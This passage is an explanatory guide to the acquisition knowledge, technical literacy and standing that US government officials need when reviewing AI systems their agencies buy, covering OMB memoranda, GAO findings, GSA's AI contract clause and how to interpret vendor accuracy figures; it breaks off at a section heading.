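# The skills AI oversight officials need in government procurement: acquisition knowledge, technical literacy and standing

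## What an AI oversight official does when a government buys AI

An AI oversight official is a public employee whose job includes reviewing the AI that an agency buys and objecting when something is wrong with it. Few people hold that title. The work falls to chief AI officers, privacy lawyers, testers, auditors and others, most of whom have other duties. They work within acquisition (also called procurement), the process by which a government buys something, from stating the need to closing the contract. Governments buy most of their AI from companies, so what an agency can do about a faulty system depends heavily on what its officials asked for and got in writing during the purchase.

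In a hypothetical but ordinary American case, a federal office that pays disability benefits has a backlog and wants to buy a model to sort incoming claims into those an examiner can approve quickly, those that lack evidence and those that look ineligible. Examiners will still sign every decision.

The program office is the team that wants the model. It holds the budget and answers for delivering the system, so an awkward test result would hurt it even more than a delay. But it cannot sign the contract. Only a contracting officer has the legal authority to sign, change and end contracts for the government. A phone agreement between a senior technologist and the vendor does not change the contract.

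### The federal rules since April 2025

On 3 April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management rules for federal agencies, issued two memoranda on AI. M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, covers how agencies use AI. It requires each agency to name a chief AI officer, the senior official who leads its AI adoption, governance and risk management. It also requires extra safeguards for high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to services. M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, covers how agencies buy AI, from the first statement of need to the end of the contract. It applies to purchases that agencies opened to offers from the end of September 2025, and to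 older contracts when agencies renew them. The two memoranda replaced the Biden administration's M-24-10 and M-24-18, which covered the same subjects. The guidance on use resembles what it replaced, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*. Neither new memorandum covers AI that forms part of a national security system.

OMB's list of memoranda, whose newest entry is dated 24 June 2026, still includes both memoranda and shows no replacement for either. M-26-04, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), supplements the buying memorandum with contract requirements for large language models and expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs contracts that other agencies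 buy through, later issued a standard AI clause effective 19 October 2026.

### Before award

In the first phase, the program office describes what it needs, its staff look at what the market offers, and the contracting officer publishes a solicitation, the formal request for offers. Objections are easiest to act on at this stage because nobody has spent much yet and the documents are easy to change. OMB memo M-25-22 requires agencies to set up procedures that let the relevant officials review a planned AI purchase and give feedback on performance and risk, and to convene a team of contracting, technical, legal and other staff. The memo does not require the program office to act on the feedback.

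The likely dispute over the claims model is whether it counts as high-impact. OMB lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact when the AI's output is a principal basis for the decision, and deciding requests for critical federal benefits is one of them. The program office can reply that the model only sorts claims and that examiners decide them. That argument has some merit, since OMB accepts that AI can be part of a decision process without being a principal basis for the outcome. But OMB also holds that AI can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision. So a reviewer would ask what happens to the claims the model puts in the "looks ineligible" pile. If examiners spend four minutes on each and reject nearly all of them, the model's sorting largely determines the outcome. If the program office still wants to avoid the label, an official must notify the chief AI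 officer in writing, and the chief AI officer can reverse the finding at any time.

In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, took the position that AI that supports the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the category that needs closer risk management (Alder, 2026, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*). Yet pre-employment screening is on OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses. The two positions are compatible if the AI only assists, which a reviewer could reasonably ask a hiring office to show.

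The program office might also call its purchase a pilot. Pilots are exempt from the minimum safeguards if they are limited in scale and duration, if the chief AI officer certifies them, and if the office applies the safeguards where practicable and, when possible, lets people opt out. A pilot that handles every new claim in six states for two years is hard to fit into that exemption. Or the office might describe the model as a feature of ordinary office software, which M-25-22 does not cover. That exception is for widely available commercial products with substantial uses besides AI, such as a word processor that corrects spelling, so a tool tailored to disability claims does not qualify.

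Leaving out documentation requirements can do as much damage as more obvious omissions. M-25-21 requires an agency to complete an impact assessment before a high-impact system goes live. This is a written analysis of the system's purpose, data, effects and costs, and the agency needs enough information from the vendor to complete it. OMB therefore requires agencies to tell vendors in advance what documentation they will have to supply. A vendor that didn't include this work in its price has reason to charge for it later or refuse to do it.

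If the reviewer and the program office cannot agree, the AI governance board is the natural place to take the dispute. Each of the larger agencies must have one, chaired by the deputy secretary or an equivalent, with the chief AI officer as vice-chair. Its members come from offices such as budget, legal counsel, cybersecurity, privacy and civil rights.

### Award

Vendors then send their offers, and the agency scores them against published criteria called evaluation factors. Program office staff usually do the technical scoring. The contracting officer chooses the winner and signs the contract, though in a large purchase a more senior official makes the choice.

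OMB requires agencies to test the systems on offer "to the greatest extent practicable" before they choose. The testers may be the program office's technical staff, people from the chief information officer's department or a specialist unit. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) describes an AI safety team at GSA that reviews uses which might be high-impact. The Pentagon goes further for weapons. Its Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees their testing independently of the program offices.

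A reviewer's objections at this point mostly concern the evidence. If each vendor reports accuracy on claims files it chose, the results don't show how the models would perform on the benefits office's own claims. The office needs results on its own past claims, including the messy ones, and a contract that lets it repeat the test later with data the vendor cannot see. For any purchase of a large language model, OMB also requires the agency to request, at a minimum, basic documents such as the acceptable use policy and a model card, which is the developer's summary of how it trained and evaluated the model.

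A reviewer can raise a sound objection too late to change how offers are scored. Suppose the reviewer decides, after vendors have submitted their offers, that the agency should favor models whose reasons an examiner can check. If the solicitation did not include that factor, the contracting officer cannot add it to the scoring. If the officer did, a losing vendor could protest to the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, which also hears complaints that an agency ignored its own published criteria. To add the factor lawfully, the agency must amend the solicitation and let vendors revise their offers, which takes time the program office will not want to give.

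### After award

After the contract is signed, a security official must authorize the system to operate. Before using high-impact AI, the agency must also finish its testing and its impact assessment. OMB requires an independent reviewer, someone in the agency who took no part in developing the system, to look for gaps in the assessment. The reviewer's comments go to the person who signs to accept the risk of using the AI. OMB encourages agencies to choose a signer who is accountable for the mission's outcome. In the benefits office, this could easily be the head of the program office.

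One argument for that arrangement is that the person who will take the blame has a reason to weigh the risk carefully. But it also means that the independent comments can go to the person who most wants the system, after the agency has bought it.

Once the model is running, a new eligibility rule or a recession can change the mix of claims, or the vendor may replace the model with a newer version. The reviewer can object that the agency didn't test the version in use, or point out that a growing share of rejected claimants win on appeal. Under M-25-21, an agency must safely stop using high-impact AI that does not meet the minimum practices. The chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system after finding in writing that compliance would raise the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations, and must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days.

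Any remedy against the vendor again goes through the contracting officer. If the claims model is a large language model that the office bought through GSA, the new clause allows the government to run its own automated assessments and to suspend the model at any time, Will reported. Contracting officers may also add the clause to existing contracts. The vendor must report a material violation to the contracting officer within 72 hours, according to the law firm Wiley (2026) in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. An AI reviewer who never speaks to the contracting officer may not learn of the violation.

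An agency regains some of the leverage it gave up at signature when the contract comes up for renewal. Many federal contracts run for a base period with options to extend, and the agency decides whether to spend more money each time an option comes up. OMB advises agencies to decide in advance what would make them retire a system, such as higher costs or worse performance. A reviewer who has kept the monthly error figures can present them as evidence when the agency is deciding whether to extend.

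Auditors may also be interested by this stage. An agency's inspector general audits and investigates it from within and reports to its head and to Congress, while GAO audits it from outside. Neither can cancel the contract, but both publish findings and recommendations, usually long after the choices they examine.

### Whom the overseers answer to

Chief AI officers, governance boards, privacy officials and most testers belong to the agency's own management. They see plans early, when the plans are still easy to change. They also report to the same boss as the program office and often share its goals. OMB, for example, charges chief AI officers with promoting AI as well as managing its risks. Langevin notes that some chief AI officers serve in an acting capacity or also hold an unrelated job. Their power to waive rules can be broad. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security adopted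 a policy that lets its chief AI officer waive any requirement in the department's AI directive, including its list of prohibited uses. In *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, Wilkinson (2026) reported alarm among experts.

Inspectors general work inside an agency but independently of its management. By law, the agency head generally cannot stop them from starting or finishing an audit. The Pentagon's operational test office is similarly part of the department but separate from the program offices whose weapons it assesses.

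It is harder to say how independent the reviewer of an impact assessment is. Langevin points out that M-24-10 gave the independent evaluation to the chief AI officer or an advisory board, while M-25-21 opens it to any internal reviewer who was not involved in development, even one who works near the developers. This reviewer's independence is less assured than an inspector general's, but the change need not make reviews worse, since a good tester from another division may know more about claims models than an advisory board does.

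GAO, Congress and OMB are all outside the agency, though OMB serves the same president as the agency head. Outsiders risk the least by criticizing, but they are poorly placed to see a draft solicitation in time to improve it. An agency that relied on them alone would learn about many of its mistakes too late to prevent them.

### The three requirements, and a reviewer who has only two

Acquisition knowledge means knowing when each choice in a purchase becomes fixed, which document fixes it, and who can still change it. Technical literacy is the ability to judge whether the evidence about an AI system supports the claims made about it, which doesn't require being able to build one. Standing is the formal authority, rank, information and reputation an official needs to make a program office answer an objection. Unlike the two kinds of expertise, it comes largely from the employer, who can take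 it away. Langevin argues that agencies' governance bodies need both AI specialists and "AI-enabling" staff, such as procurement and privacy experts, to function.

Suppose the benefits office's reviewer is a respected machine-learning engineer whom the deputy secretary recruited from industry. The engineer has technical literacy and standing but has never worked on a government contract. The engineer gets involved when the system arrives, finds that it mishandles claims from people with several part-time jobs, and demands a retest on fresh data. The contract doesn't give the office the right to a retest, so the vendor offers to negotiate a price for one. The engineer has the rank to keep the model switched off, but the office goes on paying for a system it cannot use or fix, because nobody added a paragraph to the solicitation requiring retests.

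A senior contracting specialist in this job might have acquisition knowledge and standing but little technical literacy. The solicitation is in order, the contract includes the right to test, and the program office responds to the specialist's requests. The vendor reports 94% accuracy, and the specialist accepts the figure. If 900 of every 1,000 test claims were routine and 100 came from people with irregular work histories, a model that sorted 99% of the routine claims and half of the irregular ones correctly would get 941 right (891 plus 50). The reported accuracy would be true even though the model did no better than chance for one claimant in ten. The specialist has the power to demand a breakdown but does not know to ask for one, and would not think to check whether the vendor had tuned the model on the same claims it later used as the test.

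The last reviewer, a mid-level data scientist who has worked on several technology contracts, lacks only standing. Before award, this reviewer spots the weak results on irregular work histories, drafts a requirement to address them, and sends it to the program office in time for the solicitation. The program office publishes the solicitation without it. Months later, the same data scientist, now the independent reviewer of the impact assessment, writes up the problem again. OMB requires that the person accepting the risk receive those comments but does not require a reply, so the head of the program office can sign and deploy the model the same day.

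## Knowledge of the acquisition process

The machine-learning engineer in the benefits office had no right to a retest because nobody had written one into the solicitation. To prevent this, a reviewer does not need to memorize the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for most federal contracts, which is being rewritten. The president ordered the overhaul in April 2025, and agencies have been adopting the new text through class deviations, which are standing departures from the regulation for a whole category of contracts. When the Department of Commerce (2025) adopted its version, it rescinded 14 of its earlier procurement memoranda. Formal rulemaking has followed. Law360's *FAR Council Takes Aim At Acquisitions, Contract Terminations* reported four proposed rules on subjects including acquisition planning, terminations and protests, and *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR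 Overhaul Proposed Rules* describes the next round, which covers 16 parts of the regulation. A reviewer should therefore ask the contracting officer which text governs the purchase.

### GAO's review of 13 AI purchases

Much of the evidence on where these purchases go wrong comes from GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026). The auditors examined 13 purchases in depth: four at the Department of Defense, four at Homeland Security, three at Veterans Affairs (VA) and two at GSA. They read 44 contracts and agreements that the agencies signed between September 2018 and February 2025, and interviewed senior acquisition leaders and the officials behind each purchase. They also interviewed officials at the Department of Commerce, mainly about its government-wide work.

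GAO grouped the problems that most of the five agencies raised into six areas and confirmed that all five faced each one. Three of the areas affect an agency as a whole: access to technical experts, protection of government data and intellectual property rights, and the poor fit between traditional contracting and the speed of AI development. The other three affect individual purchases: defining requirements and contract terms, testing early and continuously, and understanding prices and overall cost.

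The auditors chose the 13 purchases for variety, so the sample cannot show how common each problem is. Much of their account also relies on what officials told them. Every contract predates OMB's April 2025 buying memo, so the review describes the problems OMB set out to fix but cannot show whether the memo has fixed them.

### Ten decisions and when they close

The table lists the stages of a purchase in order, starting with the first statement of need, but in practice they overlap. An office usually settles data rights, testing and price together, in the solicitation and the resulting contract.

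| Decision | Document to read | What a reviewer can still change | What becomes fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Statement of need; description of the work | Whether to buy AI at all, and what counts as success | The problem the agency will pay a vendor to solve |
| Market research | Market research report | Which products the office considers, and what it asks vendors | Whether the office treats the product as commercial |
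| Contract vehicle | Acquisition plan; the existing contract, if there is one | The choice between a new contract, an order and another kind of agreement | The outer limit on AI-specific terms |
| Solicitation | Draft solicitation | Almost any term | The published text, unless the agency formally amends it |
| Evaluation factors | Scoring section of the solicitation; internal plan for choosing the winner | What earns credit, and how much | The grounds on which the agency may choose |
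| Data rights | License and data clauses | Who may use, share or train on the data and outputs | The agency's rights, unless the vendor agrees to sell more |
| Test and monitoring clauses | Test clauses; quality assurance surveillance plan | Who tests, how often, on whose data and at whose expense | The access the vendor owes the agency |
| Price structure | Price schedule | The unit of price, and any ceiling | The rates, usually for the option years too |
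| Option years | Option clause; performance records | Whether to extend, and what to ask for first | Another period on the agreed terms |
| Termination | Termination and closeout clauses | Whether to end the contract, and on what grounds | What the agency takes with it when it leaves |

At the requirement stage, most arguments are about wording. A traditional statement of work tells the vendor how to do the job. A performance work statement describes the results the agency wants, and OMB strongly encourages agencies to use performance-based techniques for AI. If the benefits office asks only for "an AI tool to sort claims," a reviewer has nothing to enforce. The office could instead require the tool to correctly sort at least 90% of claims from people with irregular work histories, which the reviewer can test on a sample the agency selects. Officials of Project Maven, a Pentagon program that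 analyzes imagery, told GAO that without clear requirements in their early contracts they could not hold vendors to weekly deliverables.

Agencies sometimes get AI that their requirements did not call for. GSA, for example, bought software for tracking building maintenance, and the vendor offered a chatbot as an extra. A reviewer who looks only at purchases labeled as AI would miss such a case. OMB tells agencies to consider requiring vendors to notify them before adding new AI features to a system under contract.

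A reviewer can use market research to find out what vendors will accept. OMB wants agencies, where practicable, to seek demonstrations in conditions close to real use. A reviewer who attends can ask each vendor whether it would allow tests on data the vendor cannot see, and at what price. If three out of four agree, the program office will find it hard to argue later that vendors would refuse. The office also uses the research to decide whether the product is commercial, meaning that the vendor sells it to the general public. The office can buy commercial products through faster procedures, but negotiations usually start from the vendor's standard license, which was written for other customers.

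A reviewer who isn't invited to these early meetings may be able to join them through the privacy office. OMB requires agencies to involve their senior privacy officials from the planning stage when a purchase involves personal data, as any purchase of a disability claims model would.

### How much room each kind of agreement leaves

Under the normal rules, a new contract gives the agency the most freedom to set terms, but it takes time. The agency writes the solicitation and can include any lawful term that vendors will accept at a price it is willing to pay. After considering GSA's ready-made contracts, VA chose a new contract for a system to find signs of suicidal thinking in veterans' survey responses.

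Ordering from an existing government-wide contract is quicker because GSA or another agency has already chosen the vendors and negotiated prices and general terms. The ordering office can describe its own needs, but the order must fit the contract's scope and terms. A reviewer should read that contract before the office commits to it.

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) wanted generative AI to help local communities draft hazard mitigation plans, which set out how a community will reduce its losses from future disasters. Officials told GAO that they could not meet key deadlines if they awarded a new contract for their specific requirements. They used an existing contract instead, which limited the AI terms they could include, so they could not require the vendor to test the planning features after award and improve them.

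An other transaction agreement is a US agreement outside the FAR, which certain agencies may use, often to pay for a prototype. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed such agreements with four leading AI companies, each with a ceiling of $200 million. These agreements give both sides the most room to negotiate. Companies that avoid government work because of its accounting rules or intellectual property demands can negotiate those away. But few standard clauses apply automatically, so a reviewer has to ask for every protection the agency wants. GAO has found that these agreements carry a risk of reduced accountability and transparency compared with FAR contracts. If the Pentagon held a competition for the prototype and the prototype succeeded, it can award the production work without another competition. The prototype agreement may therefore be the agency's last chance to bargain while companies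 are still competing for the work.

Federal policy now pushes agencies toward existing contracts. In July 2025 OMB directed them to consolidate purchases through GSA. The rewritten FAR generally requires them to buy commercial products when possible and to use government-wide contracts in certain circumstances. More offices will therefore, like FEMA, have a fast route to a vendor on terms that someone else negotiated.

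### What to settle before signature

Evaluation factors determine what vendors compete on. A vendor that lets the agency move its data to a competitor gains nothing if the solicitation gives no credit for it, and may lose on price. OMB suggests several practices that agencies can score, including thorough documentation and pricing that does not penalize a customer for using other suppliers. Writing useful factors also takes technical knowledge, which VA officials told GAO they lacked on one purchase. Federal law restricts who may see vendors' offers during the competition, so a reviewer who wants to examine the test results needs a place on the evaluation team before the offers arrive.

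Data rights are the contract terms that define what the government may do with data, model outputs and software. FEMA had trouble with them on another system, which used computer vision to assess disaster damage to buildings from aerial images. Officials told GAO that they could not share the model's outputs with other federal agencies or with states because FEMA had not obtained certain data rights at award. Damage estimates are useful largely because they can be shared with the people who run the recovery. A reviewer could have caught the gap before the solicitation went out by asking who else would need to see the results. After award, an agency can still try to buy the missing rights, but it has only one possible seller.

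OMB now requires contracts to include many of the terms a reviewer would want, where they apply. Contracts must set out which intellectual property belongs to the government and which to the vendor. They must permanently bar the vendor from using the agency's nonpublic data, or the outputs, to train publicly or commercially available AI without the agency's explicit consent. They must also address privacy, protect the agency against lock-in, where switching vendors becomes too expensive, and ensure compliance with the safeguards for high-impact AI.

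The contract must also let the agency monitor and evaluate the system regularly, for example every quarter. The agency must run its independent evaluations on data it has defined, and the vendor must provide the access and time for them. The agency may let the vendor do the testing instead, but it must watch the tests closely and demand results detailed enough to verify or reproduce, if practicable. The contract must not stop officials from sharing the test results within the agency.

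Other terms are only recommendations. OMB encourages agencies to require vendors to meet performance standards before deploying a new version, or to return to the old version if the new one falls short. A reviewer should know which terms are mandatory. The reviewer can tell a program office that OMB requires a right to test, but has to persuade it that a right to go back to the old version is worth paying for. The memo also binds only the agency, so if the agency leaves a mandatory term out of the contract, the vendor can reasonably reply that it never agreed to it.

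A right to test achieves little unless someone is assigned to use it. That assignment belongs in the quality assurance surveillance plan, the government's plan for checking the vendor's work. One test at delivery is not enough, because most of the contracts GAO examined in depth were for services, and a vendor can keep changing a service after the agency accepts it.

The unit a vendor charges by can matter as much as the price. The Army wants AI to improve targeting on the XM-30, its planned infantry combat vehicle. Officials told GAO about proposals that included license fees of around $300,000 per vehicle per year, which would have added more than $500 million a year to the cost of the vehicles. That total implies a fleet of roughly 1,700 vehicles, and fees of more than $10 billion over 20 years if the fee never rose. Under a flat fee, the Army would pay as much to license the software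 for a vehicle in storage as for one in the field. The Army rejected the proposals, which would have been much harder to do once the software was in the vehicles, and is exploring cheaper licensing models.

Paying by use can be a poor fit for heavy users. GSA chose usage pricing for USAi, its chat platform for federal agencies, because it expected most employees to use the platform lightly. An office that runs every disability claim through a model uses it heavily, and its bill would rise if a recession brought in more claims. A reviewer there might ask for an annual ceiling on charges. The office also needs to budget for computing. Officials on Project Linchpin, which builds shared AI infrastructure for the Army, told GAO that buyers often count the cost of training a model but overlook the infrastructure that keeps it running.

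### Option years and termination

The contracting officer can exercise an option to extend without asking the vendor, but only on the terms already agreed. OMB's buying memo also covers renewals, so an older contract with no testing rights should gain them when the agency extends it, but the vendor must sign the modification that adds them. The agency has to negotiate the modification before exercising the option, while it can still let the contract lapse.

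The work has to start well before the contract expires. A common federal clause requires the government to give the vendor preliminary notice 60 days before expiry. If the contract ends on 30 September, the notice is due by 1 August, and a retest that takes six weeks has to begin by about 20 June.

The contracting officer will also need a written record of any problems. FEMA staff found that the damage-assessment model did not reliably distinguish between types of dwelling, and they expected it to be less accurate on images from regions unlike those in its training data. They gave the vendor their input on accuracy but did not document it. GAO found that FEMA had recently chosen to continue with the vendor for another 12 months. A written record might not have changed that decision, but it would have given other FEMA staff who used the same contract a way to learn of the flaws. In February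 2026, Homeland Security reported that FEMA had retired both this system and the planning tool.

An agency can usually end a contract early by terminating for convenience, meaning for its own reasons, and paying the vendor for the work done and certain costs. If the vendor has failed to perform, the agency can terminate for cause. That can make the vendor liable for damages, but it also makes a dispute over fault more likely, and a reviewer's test results become evidence in that dispute. In both cases the agency will want its data in a format that another vendor can use. OMB advises agencies to start the transfer as soon as they decide not to extend the contract, but by then they can insist only on the handover terms they negotiated at the start.

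### GSA's clause for large language models

An office that orders from a GSA contract depends on the terms GSA has negotiated, so GSA's new AI clause could give testing rights to buyers who never thought to ask for them. The first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), covered contracts for AI capabilities in general, but the final version is narrower. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, it applies when an agency buys a large language model, or a product in which one is a material feature, such as a chatbot or document tool, and government data passes through it. It does not apply to models that a contractor uses only internally. GSA planned to add the clause in November 2026 to its Multiple Award Schedule, the catalog of pre-approved vendors from which agencies order. The clause would probably not have helped with FEMA's damage-assessment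 system or the XM-30's targeting software, because both rely on computer vision.

Several of its provisions cover changes to the model. The vendor must notify the government within seven calendar days of identifying a material change that makes the outputs less accurate or more biased, or that weakens the safety guardrails. Before retiring a model, the vendor must use reasonable efforts to give the agency access to the successor while the old model is still running, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one (Zava, 2026, *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*). The agency may run its own automated benchmarks on the version of the system its users have, and the vendor must make best efforts to provide the tools. At closeout, the vendor must delete the government's data and anything it built for the agency, including fine-tuned model weights, and document the deletion,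 unless the agency directs otherwise in writing.

For AI agents, the vendor must supply a summary of the steps the system recorded, such as the sources it retrieved. According to the clause, this summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning." A reviewer can use it to see which records an agent consulted about a claim, but not to establish why the agent recommended rejecting the claim.

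The clause overrides conflicting terms in the vendor's agreements, including those that a user accepts with a click. This matters for commercial products, whose standard licenses might otherwise forbid benchmarking. The clause also protects vendors. Will reported that if the government terminates for cause, the clause caps the contractor's liability for decommissioning costs at 25% of the affected order. If an agency ended a $4 million order for cause and spent $1.6 million on decommissioning, it could recover at most $1 million.

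Contractors had objected strongly to the drafts. PSC (2026), an association of federal contractors, welcomed parts of the June version but asked for a phased timetable and changes to obligations it considered unworkable for developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule. GSA then passed duties down only to subcontractors that handle government data, which is close to what Nvidia had requested.

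The final clause got a better reception. *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) quotes Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who called it a significant improvement and a stronger foundation for protecting government data. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, considers the language on "unbiased AI principles" unworkable and was relieved that GSA had removed most of it. But the government kept the right to assess models for "unsolicited ideological content," and Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation objected that the phrase could mean very different things to different people. Anex-Ries also thought an administration could still use the clause to put political pressure on a vendor. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, said parts of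 the clause could discourage technology companies from selling to the government.

The critics have a point about the wording, which lets the government assess a model for bias, truthfulness, safety and any other factor it chooses. An official could use it to go looking for political opinions. But the same breadth is useful to a reviewer, because it would let the benefits office test how a language model treats people with several part-time jobs.

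Before enforcing the clause, a reviewer needs to confirm that it is in the contract. Older contracts may lack it, and other agencies may work from different documents. In October 2026 the Pentagon sent its acquisition leaders its own guidance on buying AI (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

The reviewer also has to notice how firm each duty is. A vendor that must use "reasonable efforts" to provide early access to a new model has not guaranteed that access. The seven-day notice period starts when the vendor identifies a harmful change, so a vendor that never looks for one may never have to report it. The agency therefore needs to take its own regular measurements and have its test cases ready before a new model arrives, because, as Zava points out, an evaluation window is of little use to an agency without its own tests.

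Many agencies buy models through a reseller or integrator that does not control when the developer retires them. In that case the contractor has to pass on the developer's notice within five business days and make best efforts to arrange access to the successor. Zava cites a recent notice in which Anthropic told developers on 30 September 2026 that it would retire one of its Claude models on 30 November, 61 days later. A contractor that used all five business days would have told the agency on 7 October, leaving 54 days to test a replacement, fix any problems and switch over.

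### Whether process knowledge causes delay

Program offices often complain that officials who know the procurement rules use them to slow things down, and they have reason to worry about time. All five agencies told GAO that traditional contracting is poorly suited to the speed of AI development. Senior VA leaders said contracts under the FAR can take two years to award, because of market research requirements and an approval process that can last up to a year. They said agencies buying at that pace are no longer buying innovation. A vendor may replace its model more than once in two years, so the version the agency tested might no longer be available when it signs the contract.

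VA leaders said a contract can take two years. They attributed the delay to research and approvals, and did not mention technical objections. A two-week review would take up about 2% of that time. However, two years is not an average, and GAO did not compare purchases with and without expert reviewers. Too little expertise can also cause delays. Officials behind a Homeland Security system for detecting unusual network activity said that trouble getting access to data scientists and cybersecurity experts had delayed acquisition tasks.

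The time needed to resolve an objection also depends on when the reviewer raises it. Adding a paragraph on testing to a draft solicitation might take an afternoon, but adding it once offers are in can mean reopening the competition. A reviewer who knows this will object early and won't raise minor complaints after offers arrive.

FEMA's planning tool is a harder case because the deadlines were real and the faster route left the agency unable to make the vendor test the tool. A knowledgeable reviewer might have looked for another existing contract that allowed tests, or proposed a short order to cover the first months while FEMA prepared a new contract with better terms. If neither was feasible, FEMA could not have used better knowledge of procurement to avoid choosing between missing its deadlines and accepting the tool without the power to require tests.

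## The technical knowledge needed to judge an AI system

An agency can use its right to test an AI system only if it has someone who can design the test and judge the result. That person also has to assess the vendor's own evidence, which is often thin. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines 39 completed FactSheets, forms on which vendors answer 23 open-ended questions about AI products for US state and local governments. In 21 of them, the vendor reported no performance results. Most of those 21 named or described a measure but gave no number for it. Other vendors gave a score but described the test data only as "internal" or "proprietary."

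The forms are voluntary, and the coalition of governments that designed them publishes many of them, so vendors have reasons to be vague. In interviews, some vendors said competitors could obtain their answers through public records requests. Others build on another company's model and do not know what data that company used. A vendor might disclose more in a confidential federal offer, but a reviewer should not count on it.

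Officials also struggle to interpret the answers they do get. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024) draws on interviews in seven US local governments. One privacy specialist's department asked vendors for statistics such as R-squared, which measures the share of variation in an outcome that a model explains, but could not tell whether the reported value was good. Another team bought a chatbot without discussing the risk of false answers with the vendor.

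### What "95% accurate" means

Suppose a vendor offers the benefits office a second tool, which flags claims that include forged medical records, and says it is 95% accurate. A reviewer should ask for two separate figures. Sensitivity is the share of forged claims that the tool flags. Specificity is the share of genuine claims that it leaves alone. Assume that both are 95% and that 2% of claims include forgeries. For 10,000 claims, the results would be:

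| | Forged | Genuine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 190 | 490 | 680 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,310 | 9,320 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Only 190 of the 680 flagged claims, or 28%, are forged. The other 490 come from honest claimants. The vendor's figure is still true, because the tool classifies 9,500 of the 10,000 claims correctly, but a tool that never flagged anything would classify 9,800 correctly.

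The vendor's test could have made the tool look much better. If half the test claims were forged, 95% of the flags would have been correct, because there were fewer genuine claims to flag by mistake. The reviewer therefore needs to know how common forgeries are in both the vendor's test and the office's claims.

The office can use the same arithmetic to decide what to bargain for. Raising sensitivity to 99% would increase the share of correct flags only to 29%. Raising specificity to 99% would increase it to 66%, because the tool would wrongly flag 98 genuine claims instead of 490.

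Whether 28% is acceptable depends on what the office does with a flagged claim. If an examiner spends ten minutes checking the records, the tool could be well worth having, because forgeries are 14 times as common among flagged claims as among all claims. If the office stops payment until the claimant proves the records are genuine, it would withhold payment from 490 honest people to catch 190 forgeries.

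The reviewer should also ask what the tool would replace. In January 2023, VA retired its system for finding signs of suicidal thinking, which had not yet entered production. GAO reported that officials had concluded the system did not improve on existing tools enough to justify the extra cost. To judge the improvement, they needed the same accuracy measurement for the new system and the existing tools.

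### How many test cases are enough

If the vendor's 95% comes from a test on 100 claims, a different 100 claims would probably give a somewhat different score. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty. If a system is right on a proportion *p* of *n* test cases, the interval runs between the two values of

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

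where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If someone repeated the test many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the system's true accuracy.

The interval is about 89% to 98% for 95 correct out of 100, and about 93.5% to 96% for 950 out of 1,000. If the contract requires 90% accuracy, the larger test establishes that the tool complies, but the smaller one falls just short of doing so.

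Even 1,000 claims can be too few to test for a rare problem. If about 2% of claims are forged, a random sample of 1,000 would include only about 20 forgeries. If the tool caught 19 of them, its measured sensitivity would be 95%, with a confidence interval from about 76% to 99%. The office would do better to measure sensitivity on several hundred known forgeries and specificity on a separate sample of genuine claims, then combine the two figures using the real share of forgeries. A reviewer needs to ask how many test cases of the relevant kind produced each figure, but can leave the formula to a statistician or spreadsheet.

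The interval accounts only for random sampling error. If the vendor chose easy claims, a larger sample of them would just give a more precise estimate of how the system performs on easy claims.

### Where the test data came from

A vendor can produce a misleading score without lying. Its developers might have trained the model on some of the test claims, or tried 30 versions of the model on the same claims and reported the best result. Public datasets let buyers compare vendors, but a model's training data may have included the answers. None of the vendors in Kuehnert and colleagues' sample reported results on a public dataset, so a buyer could not compare or check the scores.

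OMB's rule in M-25-22 that agencies use their own data for independent evaluations helps with these problems. The data should be as similar as possible to what the system will process in use, and the vendor should not have access to it. The contract must also describe how the vendor examines, tests and validates the system. A reviewer can use that description to ask whether the developers ever tuned the model on the test cases.

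If the vendor hosts the model, the agency has to send the vendor its test claims, and the vendor could store them. OMB tells agencies to consider creating a test environment on their own networks, which would keep the claims secret if the model can run there. Otherwise the agency can use fresh claims for each important test and give the vendor only the total score.

The memo says agencies "must" test before award where practicable, though GAO's summary of it lists such tests as something agencies "are encouraged" to do. A program office that wants to skip this step should therefore have to explain why testing is impracticable.

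Officials also need to know who decided the correct answers. If the office scores the claims model against examiners' past decisions, the model will be marked correct when it reproduces their mistakes. Scoring it against the outcome after appeals would fix some of those, but people wrongly denied who never appealed would still count as correctly denied. The office could instead have two experienced examiners decide a sample of old claims again without seeing the original decisions. This is slow, but it also shows how often two examiners agree. If they agree on only 90% of claims, a vendor that promises 98% accuracy would need to explain how that is possible.

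### Who bears the errors

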